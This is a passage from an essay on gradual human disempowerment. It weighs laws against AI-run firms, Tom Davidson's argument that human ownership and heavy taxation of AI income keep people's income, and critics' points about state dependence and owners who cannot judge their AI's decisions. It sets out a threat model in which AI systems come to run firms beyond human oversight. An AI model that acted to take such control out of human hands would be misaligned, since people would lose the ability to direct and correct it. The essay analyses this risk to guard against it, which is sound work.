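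A company can avoid a rule about its directors by registering elsewhere, but not a rule that applies to its sales. Illinois's therapy law applies to anyone who offers therapy to people in the state, so it would cover a company registered in Buenos Aires, although Illinois might have difficulty collecting a fine.

Goods are harder to control, because a shirt looks the same whether a person or an AI planned its production. If a country banned AI-run manufacturers at home but allowed imports from those abroad, its human-run firms would be like India's small firms after 1991, which were protected from large Indian companies but not from foreign factories.

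### Owning and taxing AI-run firms

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies to Kulveit and his co-authors that it may not matter much who runs firms as long as people own them. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

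Davidson sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners, because a human owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without checking its decisions. He wouldn't necessarily regret people no longer making them either, since people are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served their interests might decide better. But without strong evidence that a company's AI did so, he would want the company to be "ultimately owned by a human", which Argentina's bill would make optional.

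Davidson concedes that few people own much capital, so the protection he describes would help those few far more than everyone else. Kulveit and some of his co-authors answered that ownership and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people without wages would depend more heavily on the state. Someone who earns $40,000 a year in wages still has that income after losing $100,000 of savings, but someone who lives on $40,000 a year from $1 million of shares has no income after losing the shares. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year, although the state would still have to protect the investments.

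People can also own something, or have money collected in their name, without controlling it. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the king, who has little say over how much it takes or where the money goes. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their powers through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, so they are a poor example of control slipping away unnoticed. A closer parallel is a shareholder who no longer follows what a company does and can't judge its AI's decisions. The shareholder still has the right to replace the AI but doesn't know when to use it.

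Owning AI-run firms might therefore replace the income that people lose when human-run organizations close, but it wouldn't keep those organizations open.

### How protections might last or fail

The best reason to expect protections to last is that a law can make the cost gap irrelevant. If nobody may buy a service from an AI-run firm, *k* is zero for that service, so *k* times the gap stays zero however large the gap grows. Governments also have a motive to pass such laws because displaced workers can vote, and Illinois has already passed one for therapy. The businesses that AI agents run have so far been weak competitors, which gives legislators time. If Imas is right, rising incomes would also increase demand for human service.

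The best reason to expect these protections to fail is that a wide cost gap makes them harder to keep. To match a rival whose costs are 5 percent lower, a firm with $1 billion of annual costs needs a subsidy of $50 million a year. If the rival's costs are 50 percent lower, the firm needs $500 million, and a government or bank that paid the smaller sum may refuse the larger. A wide gap also gives people more reason to get around legal barriers. A client who would save 5 percent by using a chatbot instead of a therapist has little reason to look for a way around the law, but at 95 percent both the client and the chatbot's supplier have a strong reason. Displaced workers could still vote but could no longer strike, and governments would collect less tax from them.

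A ban on automation is easiest to enforce where the work has to happen in a particular place and an inspector can see who is doing it, as at a port. It is much harder to tell whether a person or an AI system chose a company's prices, suppliers and investments, so laws can protect dockworkers' jobs more easily than they can keep people in charge of the company that runs the port.
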